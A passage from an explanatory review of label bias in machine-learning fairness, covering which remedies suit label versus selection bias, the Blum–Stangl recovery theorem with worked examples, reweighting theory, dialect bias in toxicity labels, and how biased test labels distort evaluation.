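These tests are harder to apply to real data. They require precise probabilities for every combination of features, and Favier and colleagues assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true label. That assumption fails when annotators react to particular words.

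### Which remedies suit which bias

Legast, Calders and Fouss compared three remedies on data with known biases in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025), and eight in a longer study, *No evaluation without fair representation* (2025). They started with records of students in Portugal and at the Open University, chosen because male and female students passed at nearly equal rates. They treated these records as fair, added bias to the training data and tested the models on the original results.

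To create label bias, they lowered boys' marks, added some random noise and applied the pass mark again:

biased mark = true mark − *β* × (half the range of marks) + noise

If marks run from 0 to 20 and *β* is 0.2, each boy loses two points before noise is added, so a boy who scored 11 fails when the pass mark is 10. The team also created selection bias in several ways. In "self-selection", weaker boys were more likely to be missing from the data, as happens when only the strongest members of a group apply for a job. In "malicious selection", the team deleted boys who had passed and girls who had failed.

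The table shows how five of the eight remedies performed with a random forest, leaving aside the most extreme levels of bias.

| Remedy | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging (an algorithm relabels borderline training examples) | Helped | Added serious unfairness | Added serious unfairness |
| Reweighing (examples count for more or less, by group and label) | Helped | Nearly restored the fair result | Nearly restored the fair result |
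| Leaving out the group column | Helped | Nearly restored the fair result | Nearly restored the fair result |
| Changing uncertain predictions until groups pass equally often | Nearly restored the fair result | Added serious unfairness | Added serious unfairness |
| Changing predictions to equalise error rates | No help or some harm | No help or some harm | No help or some harm |

Massaging is the only one of these methods that relabels the training data, and under selection bias it made things worse because the labels were already correct. Self-selection leaves the strongest boys in the data, so boys already look better than they are. Massaging can only turn boys' fails into passes and girls' passes into fails, so it exaggerated an advantage that wasn't real. Legast and colleagues write that it in effect introduced label bias into data that had none.

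The label-bias column is less favourable to relabelling than one might expect. Massaging, a relabelling method, narrowed the gaps between groups but did little for accuracy and sometimes reduced it. A model-side method that changed uncertain predictions worked better at moderate and high levels of bias. However, both methods are designed to equalise pass rates, and the team chose these datasets because their true pass rates were nearly equal. A moderation team can't assume this, because it doesn't know whether speakers of two dialects post abuse equally often. Massaging also relies on guessing which labels are wrong, so its results are weak evidence about relabelling by people who can read the tweet.

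Without any remedy, label bias did much more damage than selection bias. Randomly deleting members of one group had almost no effect beyond shrinking the dataset, which agrees with Ceccon and colleagues. Self-selection did little harm in large datasets with informative features, but it widened the gaps when the team cut the Open University data from 17 features to nine.

Favier and colleagues' own experiment, on synthetic data, partly supports this. Adversarial training gave the best results under label bias but did poorly under selection bias. Reweighing did less well than expected even under selection bias, although Favier and colleagues show in theory that it reverses one form of that bias. They suspected that their random forest was the cause, but that now looks doubtful, because reweighing worked well for Legast and colleagues, who also used random forests.

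The Twitter datasets may well have selection bias. Founta and colleagues filled part of their sample by searching for offensive words, and that search could have collected more of the hostile tweets in one dialect than in the other. A classifier might then learn to associate that dialect with toxicity even if every label were right.

### Checks to run before choosing a remedy

The most informative check is to have people who understand each group's language or circumstances judge a random sample from that group without seeing the old labels. The sample should include items labelled positive and items labelled negative. The team should count errors in each direction separately, because two groups can have the same overall error rate even if annotators are too harsh on one and too lenient on the other.

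This doesn't take a huge sample. If 30% of one group's labels are wrong and 10% of the other's, 200 examples from each group give a 95% margin of error of about eight points on that 20-point difference. With 50 from each, the margin is about 15 points, which is barely enough to show that the groups differ.

The other checks mostly use data and models that a team already has.

| Check | Result | What it implies |
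|---|---|---|
| Judge a random sample from each group again | Errors run against one group | Relabel, starting with the kinds of example that annotators got wrong |
| | Errors are rare, or similar in both groups and directions | Relabelling will do little, so look for another cause |
| Compare people with equal scores on a second measure of what the system is for, such as illness instead of cost | One group is worse off | Change the target |
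| Compare the dataset with a random sample from the same source | One group's bad outcomes are overrepresented | Collect a better sample or reweight, because flipping labels to even out the groups would add errors |
| Delete half of a group's examples and retrain | The gap widens | Collect more examples of that group |
| | The gap stays the same | More data of the same kind probably won't help |
| Predict people's group from the other features | The prediction is accurate | Label errors will fall mainly on that group, and removing the strongest proxies may help |
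| | The prediction is poor | Check each group's error rates as well as the gap, because label errors may be hurting everyone |
| Retrain without compression or privacy noise, on the same data | The gap shrinks | Change the model or the way it is trained |

Several of these results can hold at once, and none of them shows how much a remedy will help. The team can measure that in a small trial by correcting the labels in part of the training data, retraining, and testing the model on examples that the new annotators have also judged. It should then rule out a general shift towards leniency by repeating the trial with the same number of labels flipped at random within the same group, a control the 2021 experiment lacked.

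## Can a fairness constraint undo wrong labels?

A team that knows its labels are biased may not need to pay to correct them. Under some conditions, training on the biased labels with a fairness constraint produces exactly the same classifier as training on the correct labels.

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can undo the effect of wrong labels, even though it contains no information about which labels are wrong. It can do this because it adds an assumption about how the groups compare.

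### Blum and Stangl's theorem

The model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share *r* of the population. The best possible rule for predicting who is qualified accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about a fraction *η* of people. These errors are equally common in both groups and among all kinds of people.

A prejudiced labeller then changes each positive label in B to negative with probability *ν*. The labels in A stay correct, and nobody in B gets a positive label by mistake. (The full model also lets examples from B go missing.)

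Training looks for the rule that disagrees least often with these flawed labels, but considers only rules that satisfy equal opportunity *as measured on the same flawed labels*. The rule may treat the two groups differently. With unlimited data and no missing examples, training finds the true best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r* [ (1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η* ] > 0

If the best rule never errs (*η* = 0), this simplifies to *rν* < ½, which means that fewer than half of all qualified people across both groups have wrong labels. Unpredictable cases make the condition stricter. With groups of equal size, the theorem holds with wrong labels on up to 75% of B's positives when *η* is 0.2, but only 33% when *η* is 0.4. Recovery is easier when the disadvantaged group is small, because A's correct labels then make up most of the data. If B is at most a quarter of the population and *η* is below a third,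 recovery works for any *ν* below 1.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of them qualified, and one feature shows exactly who is qualified. In B, 300 of the 500 qualified people have negative labels. The table counts real errors and apparent errors, which are disagreements with the recorded labels.

| Rule | Apparent errors in A | Apparent errors in B | Total apparent errors | Real errors | Equal opportunity on the recorded labels |
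|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the qualified in A, reject everyone in B | 0 | 200 | 200 | 500 | No |
| Accept the qualified in both groups | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 200 | 700 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 500 | 800 | 1,300 | 1,000 | Yes |

Unconstrained training rejects everyone in B, because most of B's qualified people have negative labels. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the model would accept all of A's labelled positives and none of B's. To reject everyone in B, the model would have to reject everyone in A too, which would produce 700 apparent errors. Accepting everyone who is qualified produces only 300, so training recovers the true classifier.

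The true classifier passes the test because the only errors are qualified people labelled negative at random. B has 200 labelled positives instead of 500, but all 200 are qualified and typical of the qualified people in B.

If B is too large, the constraint leads the model to reject A's qualified people as well as B's. Suppose A has 500 people and B has 1,500, half of each group is qualified, and 600 of B's 750 qualified people have negative labels. Accepting all the qualified people produces 600 apparent errors, while rejecting everyone produces only 400, so the constrained model rejects everyone.

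The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a related result from the same paper as the theorem, in which B's positive examples are missing instead of mislabelled. With 300 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases on average. Agreement rose to 94.2% with 3,000 examples and 98.2% with 30,000. The test was hard because *η* was 0.4, but the model had only seven parameters, while a language model has millions. At 3,000 examples, training without the constraint did better when no more than a fifth of B's positives were missing.

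### Other fairness criteria

The result depends heavily on the choice of constraint. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 people in B are qualified and A is unchanged. The true classifier accepts 50% of A and 30% of B, so it violates demographic parity whatever the labels are. Any rule that accepts equal shares must make at least 200 real errors, by rejecting qualified people in A, accepting unqualified people in B, or both. Equal opportunity still works here. If 180 of B's 300 qualified people have negative labels, the true classifier makes 180 apparent errors, compared with 620 for rejecting everyone.

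Equal opportunity can also fail when the groups differ and the best rule sometimes errs. With *η* at 0.1, 90% of A's positives satisfy the rule but only 79% of B's do, because a larger share of B is unqualified and so more of its positives are exceptions to the rule. The constraint would therefore exclude the best rule even if every label were right.

Demographic parity can sometimes undo wrong labels, so Blum and Stangl go too far in calling it inadequate for mislabelled data in general. In the original example, the true classifier accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, and no other rule that does so makes fewer errors when measured against the flawed labels. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) later worked out exactly when demographic parity succeeds in this model for equally qualified groups.

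Equalised odds also requires that people with negative labels be accepted at the same rate in both groups, which does harm here. In the original example, the true classifier accepts 300 of the 800 people with negative labels in B (37.5%) and none of the 500 in A. The rule that equalises these rates with the fewest errors accepts all the qualified people plus a random 37.5% of A's unqualified people. This may be why the method that equalised error rates did so poorly under label bias in Legast and colleagues' experiments.

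### When some cases are harder than others

Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule is equally reliable for everyone. In practice, some cases are harder to classify than others, and biased labels do the most damage in the hard cases.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people in each of three score bands, of whom 90, 60 and 10 are qualified. A model trained on correct labels would accept the top two bands. Now suppose half of the qualified people in each of B's bands are wrongly labelled negative, which leaves 45, 30 and 5 labelled positives. Under equal opportunity, accepting the middle band in both groups produces 110 errors as measured by these labels and rejecting it produces 90, so the model rejects it in both. The model still accepts the same share of truly qualified people in each group, but that share falls from 94% to 56%.

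So a constraint can achieve fairness without recovering the right classifier. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) proved a general version of this for score-based decisions. When qualified people in the disadvantaged group are wrongly labelled unqualified, equal opportunity and demographic parity constraints still hold on the true labels, but the score threshold rises for both groups. Errors that favour the advantaged group have different effects.

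| Labelling error | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group marked unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group marked qualified | Usually fails | Holds | Holds |

(A false positive here is an unqualified person accepted. In moderation, that is a toxic post left up, not a harmless post flagged.)

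Liao and Naghizadeh also tested this on US credit scores, by lowering the recorded chance that Black borrowers would repay. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender maximising profit without a fairness constraint would have excluded all Black applicants. Every constraint they tried prevented that. A constraint can therefore be useful even when it doesn't restore the right classifier.

Sharma and Deshpande extended the recovery theorem to data in which some cases are harder to predict than others. Blum and Stangl's condition still guarantees success if *η* is the error rate on the hardest kind of case. In the three-band example that rate is 40%, so the guarantee covers wrong labels for up to a third of B's positives, but not half. Most real datasets contain some people whose chances are close to 50–50, and in those datasets the guarantee covers almost no bias.

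One of their workarounds lets the classifier abstain on doubtful cases and pass them to a person. If the best abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, the constraint recovers those decisions under the same condition. Another result applies to any kind of data, but only if the best classifier stays the best when the label probabilities change by a proportion of up to about *ε*. When no examples are missing, its condition reduces to *rν* ≤ *ε*. In the first worked example *rν* is 0.3, so the best classifier would have to stay the best under changes of roughly 30%. Sharma and Deshpande write that such simple models of bias can't represent real historical and social biases truthfully.

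### Errors in both directions

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, showing that training with a fairness constraint on flawed labels can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair.

The result depends mainly on the direction of the errors. Take the two groups of 1,000 again, but suppose 30% of B's qualified people have negative labels and 30% of its unqualified people have positive ones, which is 150 people in each case. Unconstrained training still learns the correct classifier, because 70% of the labels are correct for both qualified and unqualified people. But that classifier violates equal opportunity, because it accepts 100% of A's labelled positives and only 70% of B's, where 150 of the 500 are unqualified. Of the rules that satisfy the constraint, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels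 leaves B's decisions alone and rejects 150 qualified people in A.

Wang and colleagues prove something worse for a model that must use one rule for both groups. If the groups are otherwise identical, B's labelled positives have an acceptance rate of

0.7 × (rate for qualified people) + 0.3 × (rate for unqualified people)

This can equal A's rate, which is the rate for qualified people, only if the model accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often and is therefore useless as a classifier.

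They saw a milder version of this in the Adult census data after flipping 30% of women's labels at random. Requiring equal true positive rates lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels were untouched. The published rates imply that "positive" meant a low income in this test. If so, the constrained model classified 84% of high-earning men as low earners, up from 47%.

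Wang and colleagues describe the earlier recovery result as one for errors that are uniform across groups, but Blum and Stangl put errors only in B. These are the differences that matter:

| | Blum and Stangl | Wang and colleagues' theorem on equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Only from positive to negative | Both directions, equally often |
| Decision rule | May differ by group | The same for both groups |
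| B's labelled positives | All truly positive | A mixture |
| Effect of the constraint | Can restore the true classifier | Excludes every useful classifier |

Another of their theorems gives a formula for the unfairness that remains after a model satisfies equalised odds on flawed labels. The proof assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the model's decisions are unrelated to who is really qualified. That assumption fails in the first worked example, where the formula predicts a gap of 37.5 points between the groups' qualified people and none between their unqualified people, but the real gaps are the other way round. The researchers are still right to warn that a model can appear fair when it is not.

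The team's remedy estimates how often each group's labels are wrong and adjusts the training objective and the constraint accordingly. On Adult, with many wrong labels in both groups, one version cut the largest gap in the model's error rates from 8.4 percentage points to 1.4. Accuracy stayed at about 76%, compared with 83.8% for a model trained on clean labels, so correcting the labels would have raised accuracy much more. On a small credit dataset, the same version widened the gap from 2.7 points to 11.1.

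### Reweighting as a substitute for relabelling

Blum and Stangl show that reweighting also recovers the true classifier in their label-flipping model. In the first worked example, A has 500 positive and 500 negative labels, while B has 200 positive and 800 negative. Counting each of B's positives four times gives B equal totals of positive and negative labels, as in A. Among B's qualified people, the positives then count for 800 and the negatives for 300, so ordinary training produces a classifier that accepts qualified people in B.

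Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give a more general argument. They assume that the true labels satisfy a known fairness constraint, and that the biased labeller stays as close to the truth as possible while showing a certain amount of bias. Let *t*(*y*|*x*) be the true probability of label *y* for person *x*, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the labeller's probability. "Close" means that *q* minimises the average of

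∑ *q*(*y*|*x*) log [ *q*(*y*|*x*) / *t*(*y*|*x*) ]

subject to a fixed average value of a function *c*(*x*, *y*), which measures violations of the fairness constraint. The standard method for such problems introduces a multiplier *λ* for the bias and another, *μ*, to make the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log [ *q*(*y*|*x*) / *t*(*y*|*x*) ] + 1 + *λc*(*x*, *y*) + *μ* = 0

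and so *q*(*y*|*x*) is proportional to *t*(*y*|*x*) · exp(−*λc*(*x*, *y*)). For demographic parity, *c* depends only on a person's group and label. The bias therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same number for everyone in a group.

Weights can reverse that multiplication. If *w*(*x*, *y*) is proportional to exp(*λc*(*x*, *y*)), with the weights for the two labels adding up to 1, then

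*w*(*x*, *y*) · *q*(*y*|*x*) = *φ*(*x*) · *t*(*y*|*x*)

where *φ*(*x*) doesn't depend on the label. Multiplying both sides by the model's loss and averaging over everyone shows that weighted training on the biased labels is the same as ordinary training on the true ones, except that person *x* counts *φ*(*x*) times.

For example, suppose the bias divides the odds of a positive label by four, so people with a true chance of 80% get positive labels only 50% of the time. Positive labels get a weight of 0.8 and negative labels a weight of 0.2. The weighted labels are then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 positive and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 negative, which restores the 80%. People with a true chance of 50% get positive labels 20% of the time, and their weighted labels are 0.16 positive and 0.16 negative, which restores the 50%. The total weights are 0.5 and 0.32, so each person in the first group counts more in training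 than each person in the second. A flexible model can fit both groups, but a very simple one might fit the second less well.

Because *λ* isn't known in advance, Jiang and Nachum's algorithm trains a model, measures how far its predictions are from satisfying the constraint, adjusts the weights and trains again. The result therefore depends on choosing the right constraint. If two groups really differ, demographic parity will produce weights that correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

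In one test, researchers changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images of handwritten digits to "2". They then required the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. On correctly labelled test images, ordinary training achieved 88.2% accuracy, a penalty on constraint violations during training achieved 94.1%, reweighting achieved 96.2%, and training on the true labels achieved 97.9%. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had supplied the true rate of "2"s, and a moderation team wouldn't know the true rate of toxic posts.

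Reweighting also had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of 20 cases, which covered four fairness criteria on each of five standard datasets. Those tests treated the original labels as correct, so they can't show whether reweighting recovered better ones.

The two theories describe different labelling mistakes. Blum and Stangl's labeller misjudges obvious cases as often as doubtful ones, whereas Jiang and Nachum's never misjudges someone who is certain to be qualified, because dividing infinite odds by four leaves them infinite. Jiang and Nachum's theorem doesn't cover the first worked example, although weights work there too.

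Jiang and Nachum add that changing labels may be illegal in some settings, because it could count as training on falsified data. That objection seems stronger against an algorithm that flips labels to even out groups than against annotators who correct mistakes.

### Does dialect bias meet the conditions?

In moderation, Blum and Stangl's labeller corresponds to annotators who mark harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) as toxic. Annotators' errors probably do run mostly in that direction, since those in Sap and colleagues' study called fewer AAE tweets offensive once they knew the dialect. But nobody has counted how many toxic AAE tweets are labelled harmless.

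The requirement that labelling errors be random clearly fails. Annotators mislabel tweets that contain particular words, such as "ass", and this can make the measured false positive rate too low for a fairness constraint to correct the problem. Suppose 1,000 AAE tweets are harmless, and 400 of them contain a swearword used in a friendly way. Annotators mark 360 of those 400 as toxic and label the other 600 correctly. A model trained on these labels flags all 400, so its real false positive rate is 40%. By the annotators' labels, only 640 of the tweets are harmless and the model flags 40 of them, a rate of 6.25%. If the 360 errors had been spread at random over the 1,000 tweets, the measured rate would have been about 40%, and the constraint would have been applied to the right gap.

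Suppose the model also flags 5% of 1,000 harmless tweets in white-aligned English (WAE), all correctly labelled. The constraint now has to close a gap of 1.25 points, although the real gap is 35. Flagging about 12 more harmless WAE tweets would close it with the smallest increase in training loss. Unflagging AAE tweets instead would increase the loss much more, because about 80 would have to be unflagged and 72 of those are labelled toxic.

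These numbers are invented, and the real datasets are somewhat less misleading. Even when judged against the annotators' labels, Sap and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged AAE tweets far more often than WAE ones, so a constraint would have had a large gap to reduce. It would still have missed whatever part of the bias doesn't show up when errors are measured against those labels.

The choice of measure can make this worse. *Finding Pareto Trade-offs in Fair and Accurate Detection of Toxic Speech* (2022) describes classifiers trained to balance accuracy between African American English (AAE) and standard English. Sap and colleagues' first classifier was more accurate on AAE when scored against the biased labels, so an accuracy target would have treated AAE speakers as the better-served group on that dataset.

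Reweighting by group has a similar weakness. In the earlier example of 1,000 tweets containing "his ass", annotators marked 800 as offensive when only 300 were. Correcting this would require counting each harmless label about 9.3 times. Suppose an engineer instead counts every harmless label on an AAE tweet three times. The weighted share of offensive labels on the "his ass" tweets is still 57%, so the model keeps flagging them. For another kind of AAE tweet, where annotators correctly marked 60% as offensive, the share falls to 33%, and the model stops flagging them.

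The remaining conditions are doubtful too. Speakers of the two dialects may not post abuse equally often, and the dialect of each tweet is a guess. Even people who know the dialect find some tweets hard to judge, so the theorem would hold only if the bias were small.

Errors that depend on the example are also common outside moderation. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test on a real dataset of clothing images that rejected the assumption that errors were unrelated to the image. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that ordinary training can still find the best classifier despite such errors, when error rates vary between examples but not between the two labels. If annotators misjudged 30% of the "ass" tweets in each direction, the majority label would still be right. This result doesn't apply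 to dialect bias, which runs mostly one way.

A model can allow for labelling errors if someone specifies what the errors depend on. *ProbLog4Fairness* tests this on celebrity photographs labelled for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. The method assumed that errors depended on whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurry photo. Training on cleaned labels improved F1 by about 10%, and modelling the errors achieved part of that improvement.

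An engineer could try the same with words. Jiang and Nachum's method allows many overlapping groups, so AAE tweets containing "ass" could have their own weight. To set it, the engineer would need people who understand the dialect to judge how often a sample of those tweets is really toxic. A few hundred judgements per word might be enough, far fewer than relabelling the whole dataset would require. But this would work only for the words on the engineer's list, and only if the original annotators' mistakes with each word were otherwise close to random.

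## Which labels should score the comparison?

The recovery theorems evaluate a classifier against the true labels, which a mathematician can assume are known. An experimenter usually splits one dataset into a training part and a test part, so the same annotators label both. A classifier then scores higher if it copies the annotators' mistakes than if it predicts the true labels.

### Two models with the same measured error rate

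Suppose a test set has 1,000 tweets in African American English (AAE), of which 700 are harmless and 300 toxic. The annotators labelled 100 of the harmless tweets as toxic and labelled the rest correctly. Two models each catch 250 of the toxic tweets. Model A also flags the 100 mislabelled tweets and 60 other harmless ones, while Model B flags the same 60 but none of the mislabelled ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
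|---|---|---|
| Measured false positive rate (FPR) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| True FPR | 160 of 700 (22.9%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |
| Measured F1 | 86.4 | 70.4 |
| True F1 | 70.4 | 82.0 |

The measured FPR can't distinguish the models because it covers only tweets labelled harmless, which leaves out the 100 harmless tweets mislabelled as toxic. Because of those 100, Model B appears to miss 150 toxic tweets when it actually misses 50. An engineer who went by these scores would choose Model A, although it wrongly flags nearly three times as many harmless tweets as Model B.

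A bigger test set wouldn't help. If the same annotators labelled ten times as many tweets in the same way, both models would get the same scores with smaller margins of error.

### The 2021 scores

This problem affects the F1 scores that Zhou and colleagues reported, as they acknowledged. Their relabelled classifier scored 0.69 points below the plain one. The relabelling had changed 12% of the toxic labels on AAE tweets, and if the test labels were equally faulty, roughly 150 harmless AAE tweets in the test set were labelled toxic. If the plain classifier flagged all 150, a classifier that flagged none of them but otherwise behaved identically would score about 1.7 points lower. The relabelled classifier could therefore be better at the task than the plain one despite its lower score, or it could be worse, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

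The FPR has the other weakness, because its fall from 16.84% to 12.69% does not measure any change on the mislabelled tweets, which relabelling was meant to help most. The FPR may therefore understate the benefit of relabelling, but it would also leave out the improvement from a model-side method that stopped flagging those tweets.

The team published three test tweets as examples of annotation errors. The classifier with the highest FPR on AAE, which was trained on the "easy" subset, agreed with the annotators on all three, so the scoring counted its three wrong predictions as correct.

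Relabelling also did best in the comparison of tweets by African American and white authors. That comparison uses no toxicity labels, so faulty test labels can't have distorted the result.

### Measured gaps can be too large or too small

Biased test labels can make the gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is, so researchers can't treat the measured gap as a minimum.

The clearest demonstration comes from image segmentation, in which a model traces the outline of something in a picture. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the traced regions for some of the women. It scored the models by overlap, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. With half of the women's labels altered, the models did worse on women by 11.4 percentage points when scored against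 the altered labels, but by 5.5 when scored against the originals. With three quarters altered, the gap against the altered labels fell to 10.0 points, which would suggest that the models were getting fairer, but the gap against the originals rose to 17.0.

Medical researchers have seen this problem in labels that nobody altered on purpose. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compares age groups using two sets of labels, one from experts and one from an automated tool. Its measure is a ratio that equals 1 when the groups fare equally well. The ratio was 0.871 against the experts' labels and 0.815 against the automated ones, so the automated labels exaggerated the disparity.

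Compas, the dataset on reoffending, may have the opposite fault. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines what would happen if white defendants reoffended as often as the records show Black defendants doing, but some of the white defendants' offences went unrecorded. Under most of the error patterns considered, the true disparities in the tool's error rates were larger than the measured ones.

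Faulty labels are also common enough to matter. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites an analysis that found errors in up to 37% of the annotations in MS COCO, a standard image dataset.

### Simulated data with known true labels

Real datasets rarely come with true labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, made their own. They objected that researchers acknowledge label bias when designing fair models but overlook it when evaluating them. For one set of tests, they generated people, true labels and biased labels, making the true labels independent of the protected trait. For another, they took the Compas dataset, treated its records as correct and generated a biased copy.

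They compared six classifiers. Three made no attempt at fairness: an ordinary one trained on the biased labels, an ideal one trained on the true labels, and one that guessed at random. Another used reweighing. The last two added a penalty for treating the groups differently:

(average predicted probability in the protected group − average predicted probability in the other group)²

One applied this penalty to the training data. The other, the team's own proposal, applied it to a large collection of unlabelled examples.

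The fair classifiers sometimes had a lower F1 than the ordinary one when scored against the biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy. When scored against the true labels, the same classifiers beat the ordinary one, and their lead grew as the team added more label bias.

The result partly follows from how the team built the data. If the true labels favour neither group, a classifier that accepts unequal shares of the two groups must be making some mistakes. Fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since random guessing is also fair. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the true labels favour neither group. In the original Compas data, where the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, the fairness methods lowered the true F1 at first and raised it only once the label bias was severe.

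Wick and colleagues then kept label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the protected group scarcer in the training data. Reweighing and the penalty on training data both overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The penalty on unlabelled data kept the groups' selection rates nearly equal, because the unlabelled examples didn't have the selection bias.

The simulation shows that changing the test labels can reverse a ranking of methods. But none of the six classifiers uses relabelling, so the simulation can't show whether relabelling would rank higher or lower.

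### Guessed and real exam results

Simulated bias is tidier than real bias, and a researcher may build the same assumptions into the data as into the method under test. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, therefore used bias that came from people. They produced a dual-label dataset, which has both a biased and a less biased label for each example. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders's doctoral thesis (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

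The researchers started with a public dataset of exam grades for 856 high-school students, half of them boys. Every student had sat the exam, and teachers usually mark to a set scheme, so the researchers treated the actual pass or fail result as the fairer label. About 84% of the girls and 81% of the boys had passed.

They then asked volunteers to rank eight students and predict their grades without seeing any exam papers. Each volunteer saw a profile of each student, with eight facts and a first name that revealed the student's sex. Some first saw material suggesting that boys do worse, such as two boys with grades of 5 and 10 out of 20 next to a girl with 17. In a pilot study, volunteers had given some profiles lower grades when the name was changed to a boy's.

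To turn the rankings into labels, the researchers relabelled the bottom two students in each group of eight as "fail" and the top two as "pass". The others presumably kept their real results.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Really passed | 361 | 346 |
| Passed, but labelled "fail" | 54 (15%) | 105 (30%) |
| Really failed | 67 | 82 |
| Failed, but labelled "pass" | 17 (25%) | 7 (9%) |

The gap in pass rates grew from under 4 percentage points to about 18. Some passing students were labelled "fail" and some failing students "pass", and these errors followed stereotypes, whereas most simulations flip labels at random. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, 94 had passed but were labelled "fail". Among the heaviest drinkers, the same error affected a slightly larger share of girls (37%) than boys (34%), but far more boys were in that group. Part of the bias against boys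 therefore came through their habits.

### How the ranking of methods changed

Lenders and Calders trained models on the guessed labels using four fairness methods and scored them on both sets of labels. Two of the methods, massaging and situation testing, correct the data before training. Massaging is the relabelling algorithm that Legast and colleagues also tested. Situation testing looks for people who fared worse than similar people in the other group. The other two methods change the training and aim for equal pass rates.

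Massaging and one of the training methods, called reduction, looked effective when judged by the guesses. Both narrowed the gap in pass rates when judged by the real results, but they predicted who had passed less accurately than a model with no fairness method. Lenders calls this a form of window dressing, because more boys got a "pass" but not necessarily the boys who had earned one. Situation testing looked more promising, especially with logistic regression, though its success depended on the type of model. The second training method kept acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap.

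Scoring against the less biased labels revealed weaknesses in one relabelling method and one model-side method. The best of the four methods was another that corrects the data. This gives some support for correcting labels, provided the algorithm can identify the wrong ones, which massaging does only by guesswork.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, ran ten methods on the same students. Four change the data, five change the training, and one sets a separate cut-off for each group. They used a small neural network and tried each method at several strengths. On the guessed labels, more fairness meant less accuracy. On the real results, fairness and accuracy rose together, and the methods that did better on the usual trade-off did worse. The two invented models show that this can happen because a method can stay accurate on prejudiced labels by reproducing the prejudice.

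That finding is about how to score methods, and it doesn't favour either remedy. Defrance and colleagues also found that methods that change the data struggled to reach very low levels of unfairness. This is not good evidence against relabelling, because the test used US census survey data to predict who has public health insurance, and the team says these data have no label bias for relabelling to correct.

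Only one of the four data methods, "label flipping", changes labels. The researchers trace it to a 2015 technique for correcting noisy labels in image classification. Because it is automatic, its results are weak evidence about relabelling by people who read each case and judge it again. It did badly on some tests, but with only two groups it met the strictest limit on equal opportunity (a violation of 0.005, compared with 0.021 for the ordinary model) with no loss of performance. It did less well when the limits covered sex, age and race together.

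*ProbLog4Fairness* later used the exam data for a third comparison, testing its model of labelling errors against massaging and separate cut-offs. Both of those methods again looked better than they should have when they were scored on the guesses. When scored on the real results, the error model had a higher F1 than either, but it had the advantage of error rates estimated from the real results, which the other two methods never used.

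All three comparisons rest on the same 856 students, and only 149 of them failed. Even if every student were used for testing, the gap between the pass rates of 428 boys and 428 girls would have a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same students is more precise, but small differences in rank could still be due to chance. The real results also aren't perfectly fair, since some families can pay for tutors.

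### Newer datasets with two sets of labels

Most of the newer dual-label data are images. They include the celebrity photographs with cleaned labels, which *ProbLog4Fairness* also uses, and IMA++, a collection of 2,394 skin lesion images with two to five outlines each. Some annotators draw tightly around a lesion and others loosely. Parikh and colleagues gave half of the darker-skinned patients' images a loose outline for training, then scored the models against the reference outlines. The table also shows their results for faces with half of the women's labels altered.

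| Training method | Faces: overlap (%) | Faces: gap (points) | Skin lesions: overlap (%) | Skin lesions: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 19.6 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0 | 5.6 | 79.6 | 13.6 |
| Adversarial training | 92.4 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 13.9 |
| Learning each group's labelling style | 96.8 | 0.5 | 85.8 | 6.7 |

In the last method, which is the team's own, the model learns during training how the labels differ between the groups, then draws every outline in the style of the group with better labels. It leaves the training labels unchanged, so a model-side method can do very well on clean test labels if it is designed for the actual fault. It requires knowing which group has the better labels, and the team didn't compare it with relabelling.

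The standard methods had mixed results, although the paper concludes that they fail. They did nothing useful for faces, but on skin lesions they cut the gap by about 30%, with a small loss of overlap.

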